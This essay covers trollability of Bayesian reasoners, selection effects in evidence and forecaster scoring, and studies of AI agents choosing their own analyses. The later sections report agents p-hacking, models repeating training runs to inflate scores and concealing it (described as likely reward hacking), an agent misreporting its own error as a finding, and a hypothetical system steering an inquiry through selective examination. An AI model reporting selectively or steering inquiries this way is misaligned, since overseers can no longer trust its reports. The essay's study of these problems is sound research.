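*An Untrollable Mathematician* calls a reasoner trollable if a *troll*, a person or program that chooses the order of the theorems, can drive the reasoner's beliefs up or down as far and as often as it likes while saying only true things. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, proved that every computable Bayesian that updates on theorems in the ordinary way is trollable. The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

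It assumes that a program can compute the reasoner's credences, that these credences respect the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem of Peano arithmetic has a credence of 0. For any x with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, the troll needs a theorem t whose credence, given x, is at most 1/2.

If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a credence above 1/2 given x. The negation of any sentence the axioms refute is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2. A program could therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing each sentence's credence and comparing it with 1/2.

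No program can answer "theorem" or "refutable" for every sentence and be right about all the theorems and all the refutable sentences, even if it may give either answer for the undecidable ones. Searching for a proof and a refutation side by side fails because the search never ends for an undecidable sentence. For any program that always gives one of the two answers, there is an arithmetic sentence g that states "this program answers 'refutable' when given g". If the program answers "refutable", one can prove g by running the program, so g is a theorem and the answer is wrong. If it answers "theorem", the run refutes g, so that answer is wrong too.

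So the troll can always find a suitable t, and shows the reasoner that x implies t. If x is false, the implication holds automatically, so the probability of not-x loses nothing. If x is true, the implication holds only if t is true as well. The new odds are therefore

P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t | x) × P(x) / P(not x)

Since P(t | x) is at most 1/2, the odds of x fall by at least half. (Showing t by itself might not work, because t could be just as surprising if x is false.)

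After the update the reasoner still meets all three assumptions, so there is another theorem whose proof would halve the odds of x again. Starting from even odds, five such proofs lower the odds to 1:32 or less, a credence of at most about 3%. This can happen even if x is a theorem whose proof the reasoner hasn't yet seen.

To raise the credence, the troll applies the same method to not-x. It finds a theorem whose credence given not-x is at most 1/2, and proves that not-x implies it. This cuts the odds of not-x by at least half, so the odds of x at least double. Ten of these proofs raise the odds of x from 1:32 to at least 32:1, or about 97%, and ten more of the first kind bring the credence back down. If the axioms never settle x, and the reasoner never gives it a credence of exactly 0 or 1, the troll can keep moving the credence up and down forever.

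### Why predicting the troll doesn't help

One might blame the reasoner for ignoring how the troll chose its theorems. Salow's reader of the creationist book discounted it because they knew its author would leave out unfavourable facts. A participant in a discussion at MIRI made this point to Demski using the example of a pit of coloured balls. If someone shows you balls from the pit, what you infer from them should depend on how that person picks them.

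One obvious repair is to have a Bayesian update on the fact that a sentence is provable, rather than on the sentence itself. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski had already shown that such a reasoner is still trollable. He then sketched an argument that the troll needs no skill to mislead it. The troll can go through all the theorems of arithmetic in any order, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and show that x implies each one. If the axioms don't settle x, the reasoner's credence in x falls towards 0.

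The reason is easiest to see for the simpler reasoner in Garrabrant's proof. After n steps, its odds on x are the probability that x and the first n theorems are all true, divided by the probability that x is false. So the odds go to 0 if the reasoner gives zero probability to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together, which it must. If it gave them a positive joint probability, then after learning enough of them it would be more than 50% confident that they are all true. It would then be more than 50% confident of every theorem and less than 50% confident of every refutable sentence, so its credences would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

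A reasoner that keeps learning theorems is therefore moving towards a collection to which it assigned probability 0. Ordinary conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability 0, so the reasoner's eventual beliefs can depend on the order in which it learns the theorems.

This troll can mislead the reasoner even if the troll is slow and entirely predictable and the reasoner has far more computing power. The extra power would help only if the reasoner found the theorems before the troll got to them, in an order the troll couldn't influence. The outcome would then depend on that order.

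### Being one's own troll

Demski worried most about this last case. The troll stands in for a bad proof order, which a reasoner's internal theorem prover could produce on its own.

A reasoner could mislead itself with a query policy that mathematicians often use, which is to take an unproved statement as a working assumption and see what follows. A reasoner that did this with x day after day, out of curiosity, would collect results of the form "x implies y", including one for every theorem y it reached. If it never worked from not-x and never found a proof of x, its credence in x would fall towards 0 even if x were true. This would happen without any invalid step or any wish to disbelieve x.

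Demski asked whether a reasoner should follow rules in choosing its next proof to avoid misleading itself. A reader suggested that whenever the prover shows that x implies y, it should next show that not-x implies y. Together the two results prove y, so the odds of x would shift only as far as x made y more or less likely. This removes the crudest bias but doesn't show that the credence converges, since many small shifts can still add up. At the time, Demski knew of no proof order that would guarantee convergence for the reasoners he was studying. The solution that followed changed the reasoner instead of the proof order.

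### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat, another agent foundations researcher, found a computable Bayesian reasoner whose beliefs no troll can move without limit. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented it in 2018, based largely on his notes.

The reasoner's initial credence in a sentence is the probability that the sentence ever appears in a sequence built at random. Sentences are drawn one at a time, forever, from a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance. Each one joins the sequence unless it contradicts, by elementary logic, the sentences already there.

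Demski had already proposed a similar prior. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence of sentences drawn as the order in which the reasoner learns truths. When the reasoner learns its first theorem, it updates on "this was the first sentence drawn", and likewise for each later theorem. This gives it a model of how theorems reach it. The model is crude and doesn't fit a troll's choices, but it is enough to protect the reasoner from the troll.

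As long as neither x nor its negation follows by elementary logic from what the reasoner has heard, the chance that the next sentence drawn is x is at least μ(x), however many implications the troll has proved. The credence in x therefore can't fall below μ(x). By the same argument, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x).

As a simplified example, suppose the next announcement has a 5% chance of being x and a 5% chance of being not-x. Another 45% is spread thinly over a huge number of unrelated theorems, and the remaining 45% over their negations. The credence in x starts at 50%. A troll then shows that x implies every one of those theorems, so announcing the negation of any of them would now show that x is false. The next announcement therefore has a 5% chance of establishing x and a 50% chance of refuting it, and otherwise leaves the question open. The credence in x falls to 5/55, or about 9%.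 Five implications were enough to bring the earlier reasoner's credence down to 3%, but here a practically unlimited number bring it no lower than 9%. The effect is also temporary, because once the reasoner has heard the theorems themselves, the implications no longer count against x and the credence returns to 50%.

### Why the order stops mattering

Fixed bounds alone would still allow endless swings inside them. Eisenstat's prior also converges, and the argument goes as follows.

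Suppose that μ(x) is 1%. Some finite set of sentences is large enough that everything outside it has a total probability of less than 0.01% under μ. The chance of drawing a sentence from outside the set before x or its negation is then less than 1%. New theorems can therefore change the probability of x by more than a chosen margin, such as two percentage points, only through relations among the sentences inside the set.

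Finitely many sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the announcements have ruled out every combination they ever will. From then on, a surprising new theorem can connect x only to sentences that the reasoner almost never expects to reach first, so the credence in x stays within the margin.

The combinations that survive depend on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears, not on their order. So two reasoners with the same μ who hear the same theorems in different orders will end up with the same credences. If they eventually hear every theorem of arithmetic, those credences will form a coherent distribution over the ways of completing arithmetic.

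This is the strongest protection in the literature covered here for an agent that picks its own proofs, but it does not cover leaving proofs out. An agent that never looks at some of the theorems may settle on different credences from one that looks at them all.

### What the protection costs

The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1% or more. A troll may be able to push the credence in any other sentence below 1%. A reader of an illustrated version of the result objected that the choice of protected sentences is also unnatural. Arithmetic has many infinite families of statements that differ only in a number, such as "the program halts on input n" for each n, and any μ can protect only finitely many of them to a given degree.

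The floor falls quickly as sentences get longer. If μ assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to a 50-bit sentence, the credence in that sentence can fall to about one in 10¹⁵ before the guarantee has any effect. Most interesting conjectures are longer than 50 bits, so their floors are typically even lower.

The reasoner is also limited in what it can learn. It always expects the next sentence to come from μ, restricted to what is consistent. Even after a troll has shown it a thousand theorems of the form "x implies y", it doesn't come to expect another. It also can't learn useful general facts, such as that everything a certain program prints is true. A logical inductor can learn to trust such a program well before anyone checks the individual claims.

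In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Appel tried to fix this. Eisenstat's prior rejects a sequence of announcements only if it contradicts itself by elementary logic. Appel's version draws other rules at random. Each is a program that reads the sequence so far and accepts or rejects it within a known time. One rule might reject any sequence that denies something a trusted program has printed.

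When the reasoner considers a new sentence, some rules accept only the sentence and others only its negation. A weighted coin toss decides which is true, and the rules that accept only the other drop out. A rule also drops out if it exceeds its time limit, rejects the true history, or rejects both the sentence and its negation. If the reasoner is given true theorems, the rules that get something wrong should drop out.

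Appel called several of the claimed properties handwaving, and soon found a problem with one of them. A rule can work well for a long time and then have to reject both a sentence and its negation. Because the reasoner foresees this, it becomes nearly certain that a rule that has always held will eventually fail. The problem of combining the scheme with ordinary prediction of observations also remained unsolved.

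### Why a logical inductor's prices settle

Logical inductors don't update on theorems by Bayes' rule. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices converge, because a trader could exploit endless swings by buying low and selling high.

The trader in the proof never holds more than one share. If it bought a share every day the price was low, it might buy 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. Its possible losses would then grow without limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market. If the price moves between 40 and 60 cents, the trader starts to buy below 45 cents and has the whole share by 40, then starts to sell above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. Each full swing earns it at least 10 cents in cash, and it never has more than 50 cents at risk.

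A troll that pushes the price of x down therefore gives this trader a chance to buy, just as any other cause of the drop would.

The theorem doesn't limit how many swings can happen by any particular day. If the price moved between 40 and 60 cents a million times and then settled, the trader would have made a finite profit, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. For the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, their proof also implies a cap on what each trader on the algorithm's list can ever earn. The cap doubles with each place further down the list and with each extra dollar that the trader puts at risk. The trader that watches x risks less than a dollar, so if it is kth on the list, its cap is about 6 × 2ᵏ dollars. This allows around 60 million swings if the trader is 20th, and around 10³² if it is 100th. The cap doesn't limit when the swings happen. Each sentence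 needs its own such trader, and most of these traders are far down the list, so only a few sentences are strongly protected, as with Eisenstat's prior.

### Proof orders that react to the prices

A real troll would choose each proof based on the reasoner's credences, and so would an agent that directs its own search. The convergence theorem covers both cases, with one condition about timing.

A deductive process may depend on earlier days' prices, so if the troll is a program, its choices are part of the process. The troll can't respond to a day's prices until the next day, after the algorithm has set them.

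By definition, a deductive process must produce a computable list of proofs, and a human troll, or one that tosses coins, doesn't. But the argument for convergence still works if the algorithm receives each day's proofs on that day. The buy-low, sell-high trader uses only prices, and computing the prices on day n requires only the proofs received so far.

Unlike Eisenstat's result, the theorem doesn't guarantee the same limit for every order. If x is a theorem and the process eventually covers all of arithmetic, the price goes to 1 whatever the troll does. If the axioms leave x open, its limiting price must be strictly between 0 and 1 and consistent with the other limiting prices, but these requirements don't determine a unique value. An agent's choice of proofs may therefore still affect its limiting credence in such a sentence.

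### A listener who allows for selection

Eisenstat's prior resists trolls with a fixed and mostly wrong model of how theorems reach it. It would be better to learn the right model. This is also the standard Bayesian advice about selected evidence: update on the fact that someone chose to tell you something, and take into account how they choose. In 2020, Demski argued that a computable reasoner cannot fully follow this advice. He considered a Bayesian listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another, and four conditions that each look modest:

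1. **Open-mindedness.** For any list of sentences that a program could print, the listener gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
2. **Trust.** If the speaker claims something, the listener is certain that it is true. The speaker may be selective but doesn't lie.
3. **Minimal consistency.** The credences of a sentence and its negation add up to at most 1.
4. **Computability.** A program can compute the listener's credences.

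These conditions can't all hold. By the first, the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is working through all the theorems of arithmetic. If the speaker is doing so, the listener's credence in this hypothesis can pass 50% after enough correct predictions. From then on, the listener is more than 50% confident, for each theorem, that the speaker will claim it one day. By the second condition, the listener must then be more than 50% confident of the theorem itself. By the third, its credence in every refutable sentence is below 50%. Its credences therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences, which contradicts the fourth condition.

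The difficulty arises even if the speaker is a slow program whose next claim the listener can always predict, because it comes from everything the program will ever say. Demski only sketched the proof, and several of its steps were tested in the discussion below the sketch.

One commenter asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about what the theorems are. The listener might be fairly sure that the speaker is listing theorems and yet give only a 1% chance that the speaker will ever claim a particular theorem T. Demski replied that the hypothesis is a specific program, and that this program prints T at some step. A Bayesian who is more than 50% confident of the program must be more than 50% confident of all its output, including the parts the Bayesian hasn't had time to work out.

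The commenter concluded that the argument has little to do with honesty or selection, and that the problem comes from assuming an agent can reason now about the whole output of an endless process. Demski partly agreed, and said that as research, the result would be better framed as a limit on giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn. Framed that way, it bears directly on Appel's project, because a prior that trusted theorems and could learn any rule for how they arrive would have to give up computability or consistency.

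Another commenter blamed the trust condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. A bounded listener could instead trust whatever the speaker says within, for example, the next 1,000 steps. It could hold this belief as an incomplete hypothesis, which makes predictions about only some matters. Such a listener can learn to repeat any answer it has already heard, and it can separately learn to predict the speaker. But it cannot in general combine the two to believe today everything the speaker will say in the distant future. Demski considered this a real departure from the standard treatment and found it unsatisfying, because the listener could not even consider the possibility of a perfectly honest speaker.

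Demski's post offered no practical case in which the problem would matter, but *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a 2023 reply, proposes one. Two camps of news sources each try to persuade the reader, who doesn't know how reliable any single source is. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. The case is realistic, but it requires the reader to judge the sources' reliability as well as their selection of claims. Demski had set reliability aside by assuming that the listener knows every claim is true.

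If the sketch is right, a bounded reasoner must give up at least one of the four conditions. Eisenstat's prior gives up the first, since it allows for only one way for theorems to arrive. The listener with the 1,000-step window gives up part of the second. A logical inductor keeps its credences computable by letting them be inconsistent with each other for a while. On a given day it may price "the speaker will one day claim T" at 90 cents and T itself at 20 cents. The criterion requires only that traders cannot profit from such gaps forever.

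## How can well-calibrated answers to selected questions mislead the people who rely on them?

People who rely on an agent usually see only the questions it chose to answer. If they assume the other questions would have similar answers, an accurate report can lead them to a false conclusion.

Suppose an agent inspects a machine with twenty components. Ten are new, each with a 5% chance of being faulty, and ten are worn, each with a 35% chance. The agent examines only the new ones and reports a 5% chance of a fault for each. Its answers are calibrated, since about 5% of the components it describes this way turn out to be faulty. But a reader who assumes the rest are similar expects one fault in the whole machine (20 × 0.05), when the correct expectation is four (10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.35).

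A longer track record wouldn't help this reader, because it would cover only new components.

### Three readers of one report

How badly the report misleads depends on what the reader knows about the query policy. Suppose half of all machines have twenty new components, and the other half have ten new and ten worn. Three readers know this and receive the same report, which gives each of ten components a 5% chance of a fault.

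The first reader wrongly assumes that the agent picked ten components at random. Ten random picks from a mixed machine would all be new with a probability of only 1 in 184,756, so this reader is practically certain that the machine has no worn components.

The second reader knows that the agent selected the components but not how, and thinks the agent is equally likely to have picked at random or started with the safest. The third reader knows that the agent always starts with the safest. Under that policy, both kinds of machine produce the same report, so the report doesn't help this reader tell them apart.

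| What the reader knows | Chance of worn components | Expected faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the policy nor that there was a selection | almost 0% | 1 |
| That there was a selection | 33% | 2 |
| The query policy | 50% | 2.5 |

The second reader's answer depends on which policies the reader thinks the agent might have followed. If the agent was just as likely to have started with the riskiest components, the expected number of faults falls to 1.75, because a riskiest-first agent that reports ten components at 5% has no riskier ones left.

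Even the third reader doesn't arrive at four expected faults, because that would require the agent's credences for the other ten components. This reader's expectation of 2.5 is right on average, since half of these machines have one expected fault and half have four. The reader isn't misled, but hasn't learned anything about this particular machine. If the agent had started with the riskiest components, its first answer would have shown which kind of machine it was.

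### Why the speaker's rule matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the same point with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully says that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses came up heads. What this implies about the coin depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention. Three possible rules give very different answers:

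| Speaker's rule | Credence that the coin favours heads |
| --- | --- |
| Mention every toss that came up heads | 6% |
| Mention three heads picked at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 89% |

Under the first rule, the statement implies that the other seven tosses were tails. Under the third, the listener learns nothing about those seven.

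The essay applies this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks door 1 of three and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, door 3 has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the chance is one-half. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, the chance is zero.

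Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. A reader who already knows the strongest arguments for their own side has no reason to think that an opponent's one-sided case leaves out new ones, and the facts in that case still count. Selection is most dangerous for someone who is new to a subject and hears only one side.

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares two simulated Bayesian listeners who hear only true statements. In the paper's example of a misleading truth, an investigator funded by a drug company reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. The credulous listener, which assumes that speakers want to inform, learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuasive speakers easily misled it. The vigilant listener, which allows for a possible agenda and considers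 what else the speaker could have said, took longer but inferred the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade. Vigilance is therefore a disadvantage when the speaker is honest, as it is for the second reader of the inspection report if the agent did pick at random.

### Comparing forecasters who chose their questions

The same problem affects people who use track records to decide whom to trust. Suppose two forecasters know the exact probability of every event and always state it. One answers only questions where the likelier outcome has a 95% chance, and the other answers only questions where it has a 60% chance. Their expected Brier scores are

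0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and neither could have done better on any question they answered, but the first appears to be five times as good because lower scores are better.

Forecasters can take advantage of this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) who wants to keep it low should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know the probability exactly. The first forecaster should therefore skip everything between 5% and 95%. Any forecast they make between 22% and 78% is certain to raise their average of 0.0475, because its squared error will be higher than that whichever way the event turns out.

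The choice of questions can strongly affect scores. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) examined forecasts by seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share well, and the paper cautions against applying the result to forecasting leaderboards in general. It recommends reporting scores separately for different kinds of questions.

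The usual remedy is to compare forecasters who answered the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) ranked about 2,000 forecasters by subtracting the average Brier score on each question from the forecaster's own and dividing by the standard deviation. Some competitions use a relative Brier score, which subtracts the score of the combined crowd forecast. If the true probability is q, the crowd says c and the forecaster says q, the expected relative score is

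q(1 − q) − [q(1 − q) + (c − q)²] = −(c − q)²

The difficulty of the question, q(1 − q), cancels out, leaving only how far the crowd was from the truth. If the crowd is right about every question, both forecasters in the example get a relative score of 0.

ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters with about 500 questions every two weeks, estimates how difficult each question is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

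adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

This was the leaderboard's official measure until March 2026. The leaderboard now uses an index based on the same adjusted scores, 100 × (1 − √A), where A is the average adjusted score, or 0 if that average is negative. A higher index is better. Suppose half the questions are of the 95% kind, half are of the 60% kind, and the difficulty estimates are exactly right. Both forecasters then have an adjusted score of 0.144 and an index of 62. Without the adjustment, their indices would be 78 and 51.

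*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) makes a similar correction when comparing AI forecasting systems that answered different questions. It also reports results separately for easy, medium and hard questions. A question counts as hard if the average forecast is spread evenly over the possible answers.

### What the corrections miss

Estimates of a question's difficulty depend on who answers it. Suppose that on some question, experts have an expected Brier score of 0.16 and novices have 0.24. If equal numbers of each answer, the average is 0.20 and an expert beats it by 0.04. If only experts answer, the average is 0.16 and the same forecast gets no credit. Scoring people relative to the average therefore penalizes them for choosing questions that attract strong forecasters. Estimating forecasters' skill and questions' difficulty together can reduce this problem, but only if enough people answer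 both the questions that attract strong forecasters and the ones that don't.

The adjustment also can't show how a forecaster would do on subjects they avoid. Someone who beats the crowd on elections but does worse than the crowd on epidemics can choose to answer only election questions. Their adjusted score will fairly measure their skill at forecasting elections, but a health ministry that hires them because of it will get worse epidemic forecasts than the crowd's.

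None of these methods covers questions that nobody asks. If every inspector examines only the new components, we can compare the inspectors fairly by subtracting the average score on each component, but nobody's record will cover the worn components.

The timing of settlement can also distort a record. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening within five years. After one year, four of them have happened. The other 96 questions are still open because those events still have time to happen. The settled part of the record therefore consists of four 20% forecasts for events that all happened. This distortion disappears once the five years are over, but Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, describe a related incentive problem that remains.

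In one example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match. If the players are evenly matched, she has a 75% chance of winning the series, which will end early only if she wins the second game. A forecaster who is paid when the series ends, and who values early payment 10% more, gets the best expected Brier reward by reporting 76.2%. Using tournament data from the forecasting platform Metaculus, Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that real forecasters respond to such incentives. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't remove the incentive, because that score doesn't depend on the forecaster's report.

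### Measuring the bias in chosen data

Machine learning researchers have, in some cases, measured how much a choice of data distorts a result. In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, often the ones it is least sure about. This saves labelling effort but makes the labelled examples unrepresentative.

Suppose a program sorts 1,000 images and makes mistakes on 2% of the 900 easy ones and 30% of the 100 hard ones. Its overall error rate is 4.8%. If it selects 50 easy images and 50 hard ones for labeling, its error rate on those will be about 16%. Unlike in the inspection example, the selection makes the program appear worse than it is, because hard images make up half of the selected images but only a tenth of the full set. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the full set brings the estimate back to 4.8%.

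Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, showed how to remove the bias with small changes to existing methods. Their corrections typically improved statistical estimates but didn't always improve the models. Uncorrected bias hurt simple models such as linear regression, but it could help neural networks, which have far more adjustable parameters, by reducing overfitting.

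*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) separates two biases in a model's apparent error. One comes from selecting unusual examples, and the other comes from measuring the error on the model's training examples, which makes the model look too good. If the selected examples are unusually hard, the two biases have opposite effects, so removing only one can increase the combined error. According to the same work, nearly all research on active learning for neural networks ignored the selection bias.

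Selecting results after seeing them creates a different bias. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited Orcetra, their own tool for automatically finding a good prediction model. With a 60-second limit, Orcetra appeared to outperform both FLAML and AutoGluon, two established tools, on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But it had scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the highest score, while the other two used the test data only once. Orcetra also took a median of 120 seconds, twice the limit.

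Zhang and Zhao fixed both problems and reran the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over each rival was small enough to be due to chance. Peeking at the test data accounted for only a small part of the fall. In one set of searches on 104 datasets, changing only how Orcetra selected its model lowered its share of wins by 4.8 percentage points, from 37.5% to 32.7%. Most of the rest of the fall came from giving the three tools equal computing time.

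On classification tasks, peeking raised the reported accuracy by an average of 0.27 percentage points. Zhang and Zhao had calculated an upper bound of 1.30 points from the noise in a single model's score. The increase was much smaller because all the candidates were tested on the same examples, so an easy set raised every score without favoring any candidate. Peeking made no difference on two-thirds of the datasets, but it added 3.25 points on one. The average bias grew with the number of candidates, from 0.11 points after two to 0.27 after 80. Even a small bias can change which system wins, since Orcetra's median lead over its better rival in the original classification results was only 0.10 points.

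Their paper also contains an example about calibration. Among 178 contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, those priced between 20% and 30% came true only 12% of the time. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the market was badly calibrated, but it was the largest deviation among ten price bands and came from only 33 contracts. In the six lowest bands together, 50 of 160 contracts came true, compared with the 60 expected if the market were calibrated. A calibrated market would show a gap that large by chance about 9% of the time.

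### AI agents that choose their own analyses

An AI system that does research chooses a question, runs some analyses and decides which to report. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested how this affects statistical evidence. They gave four frontier AI agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A result is usually called significant if its *p-value*, the chance of a result at least that extreme when there is no effect, is at most 5%. An analysis chosen in advance would therefore give a significant result on about 5% of these datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%.

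For comparison, an analyst who ran 15 independent tests on such data and reported the best one would find a significant result 54% of the time. With 41 tests, the rate would be 88%. Much weaker selection also raises the rate. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first one's p-value. When the agent reports the first, the result is significant 9.75% of the time, almost double the proper rate of 5%.

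An agent can mislead people in this way without intending to. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that it only has to look at the data and revise its analysis in light of the results. In their example, an agent studying the minimum wage looks at both teenagers and adults and reports on teenagers because the estimated effect there is larger. The calculation for teenagers can be correct and still overstate the evidence.

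Their remedy relies on the fact that researchers can run an AI agent again from the start, as they cannot with a human analyst. They first run the agent's finished analysis on random parts of the data and separate the parts where the result looks at least as strong as the original from those where it looks weaker. They then give these parts to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and count how often each copy chooses the same analysis. If λ is the rate at which copies choose it when the result looks strong, divided by the overall rate, then

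corrected p-value = reported p-value × λ

On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. Correcting for this multiplies a reported p-value by 2.42, so 0.03 would become 0.073, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

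Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests themselves, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count. The replay method works only if the agent selects analyses in a stable way, the chosen analysis is not too rare, and the agent truthfully describes what it did. It also corrects only the analysis the agent reported. It can give a fair p-value for a reported result about teenagers, but it can't supply a result about adults that the agent left out.

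### Agents with instructions to favour one side

*Inference After Coding Agents* asked agents for a compelling finding without specifying what it should be. Two other projects pushed agents towards a particular conclusion, and their results differ.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents personas with opposing prior beliefs and had them analyse the same data to answer the same question. It did this in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents reached different and often opposite conclusions, and many of their reports passed a methodological review. A reviewer who sees only the final analysis can judge whether it is reasonable, but can't tell how many other reasonable analyses the agent discarded. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest models appear robust to such personas.

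*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to look among defensible analyses for the result closest to a given hypothesis, with 20 runs in each group. The estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals for both. The first agent instead changed its verdicts and planned its analyses less explicitly. A reader could have noticed the problem here by comparing the estimates with the verdicts, but that check wouldn't work if the agent had selected the estimates themselves.

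### Evidence from Epoch AI

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI used to test agents on longer projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. With training time adjusted for, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper, and Fable 5's achieved none.

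Both models reported larger improvements than they had found. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), then mentioned them only in passing and only for some of its measures. Sol didn't mention its repeats. Each score came from a real training run, but a reader who didn't know about the repeats would have overestimated the method.

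Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, meaning that the models pursued a high score in a way that defeated the score's purpose. They say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, cites the evaluation as a sign that selective reporting may be common, but adds that no study has measured how much misreporting is invention and how much is selection.

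Other errors look like poor judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra on tasks from Epoch's own work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own choice of settings had caused them.

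The next round tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Such weaknesses could distort a body of research, but they don't suggest an attempt to promote any particular conclusion.

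### Steering an inquiry without a false answer

A system with aims its users don't share could deliberately do what the inspection agent did for no particular reason. Suppose the users approve any machine in which they expect fewer than two faults, and the system aims to get the mixed machine approved. It examines the ten new components and reports a 5% chance of a fault for each.

The system would pass the usual checks on its answers. Its credences are calibrated, and its expected Brier score is 0.0475 per component, much better than the 0.2275 it would get on the worn ones. A bettor would find no wrong prices to exploit. The system would also pass a test of whether it believes what it says, and a second inspector who examined the same ten components would agree with the results. The unwanted aim affects only the choice of components, and none of these checks examines that choice.

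The plan works on users who think the components are a random sample, because they expect one fault and approve the machine. Users who know that the system starts with the safest components expect 2.5 faults and refuse. On average, the system can't shift these users' expectation in its favor, for the reason Salow gave about open-eyed inquiry. But it can still keep them ignorant, so they can't tell the two kinds of machine apart and will refuse the sound ones too.

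The plan also works only if the system has some idea of which questions would produce unwelcome answers and nobody else examines the worn components. In an inspection, anyone can count twenty components and see that the report covers only ten. But users may not notice that a system has avoided some hypotheses in open-ended research, where there may be no complete list of what it could have tested.

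None of the studies described here shows an AI system deliberately steering an inquiry to serve an unwanted aim of its own. In the personas experiment and the one with explicit instructions, the researchers supplied the preferred conclusion. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested were asked for a compelling finding, and explaining the results requires no further motive. InnovationEval comes closest, because the models knew that their repeated runs would inflate the scores. But a high score was the assigned goal, and Owen and Bye do not claim to know what the models intended.

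A single report usually can't show whether an agent was steering deliberately, because an agent that examined the new components only for being easier to reach would have submitted the same ten figures. Better evidence would come from an experiment that changed a system's aims, kept its task and data the same, and gave it no instruction to favour a conclusion. If its choice of questions then shifted to suit its new aims, that would point to deliberate steering.

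## Can a non-exploitability test be extended to the choice of what to examine?

All the checks that the inspection agent passed graded its answers. A similar test can grade its choices by checking whether it keeps rejecting advice that promises better results, despite having no good evidence against that advice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops such a test for repeated decisions of any kind. When the decision is which question to examine, an agent that passes the test cannot forever ignore a more valuable question that stays available. But someone must first assign a value to each question, and the agent can still ignore the more valuable one for a very long time.

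### Why a logical inductor's advice is not enough

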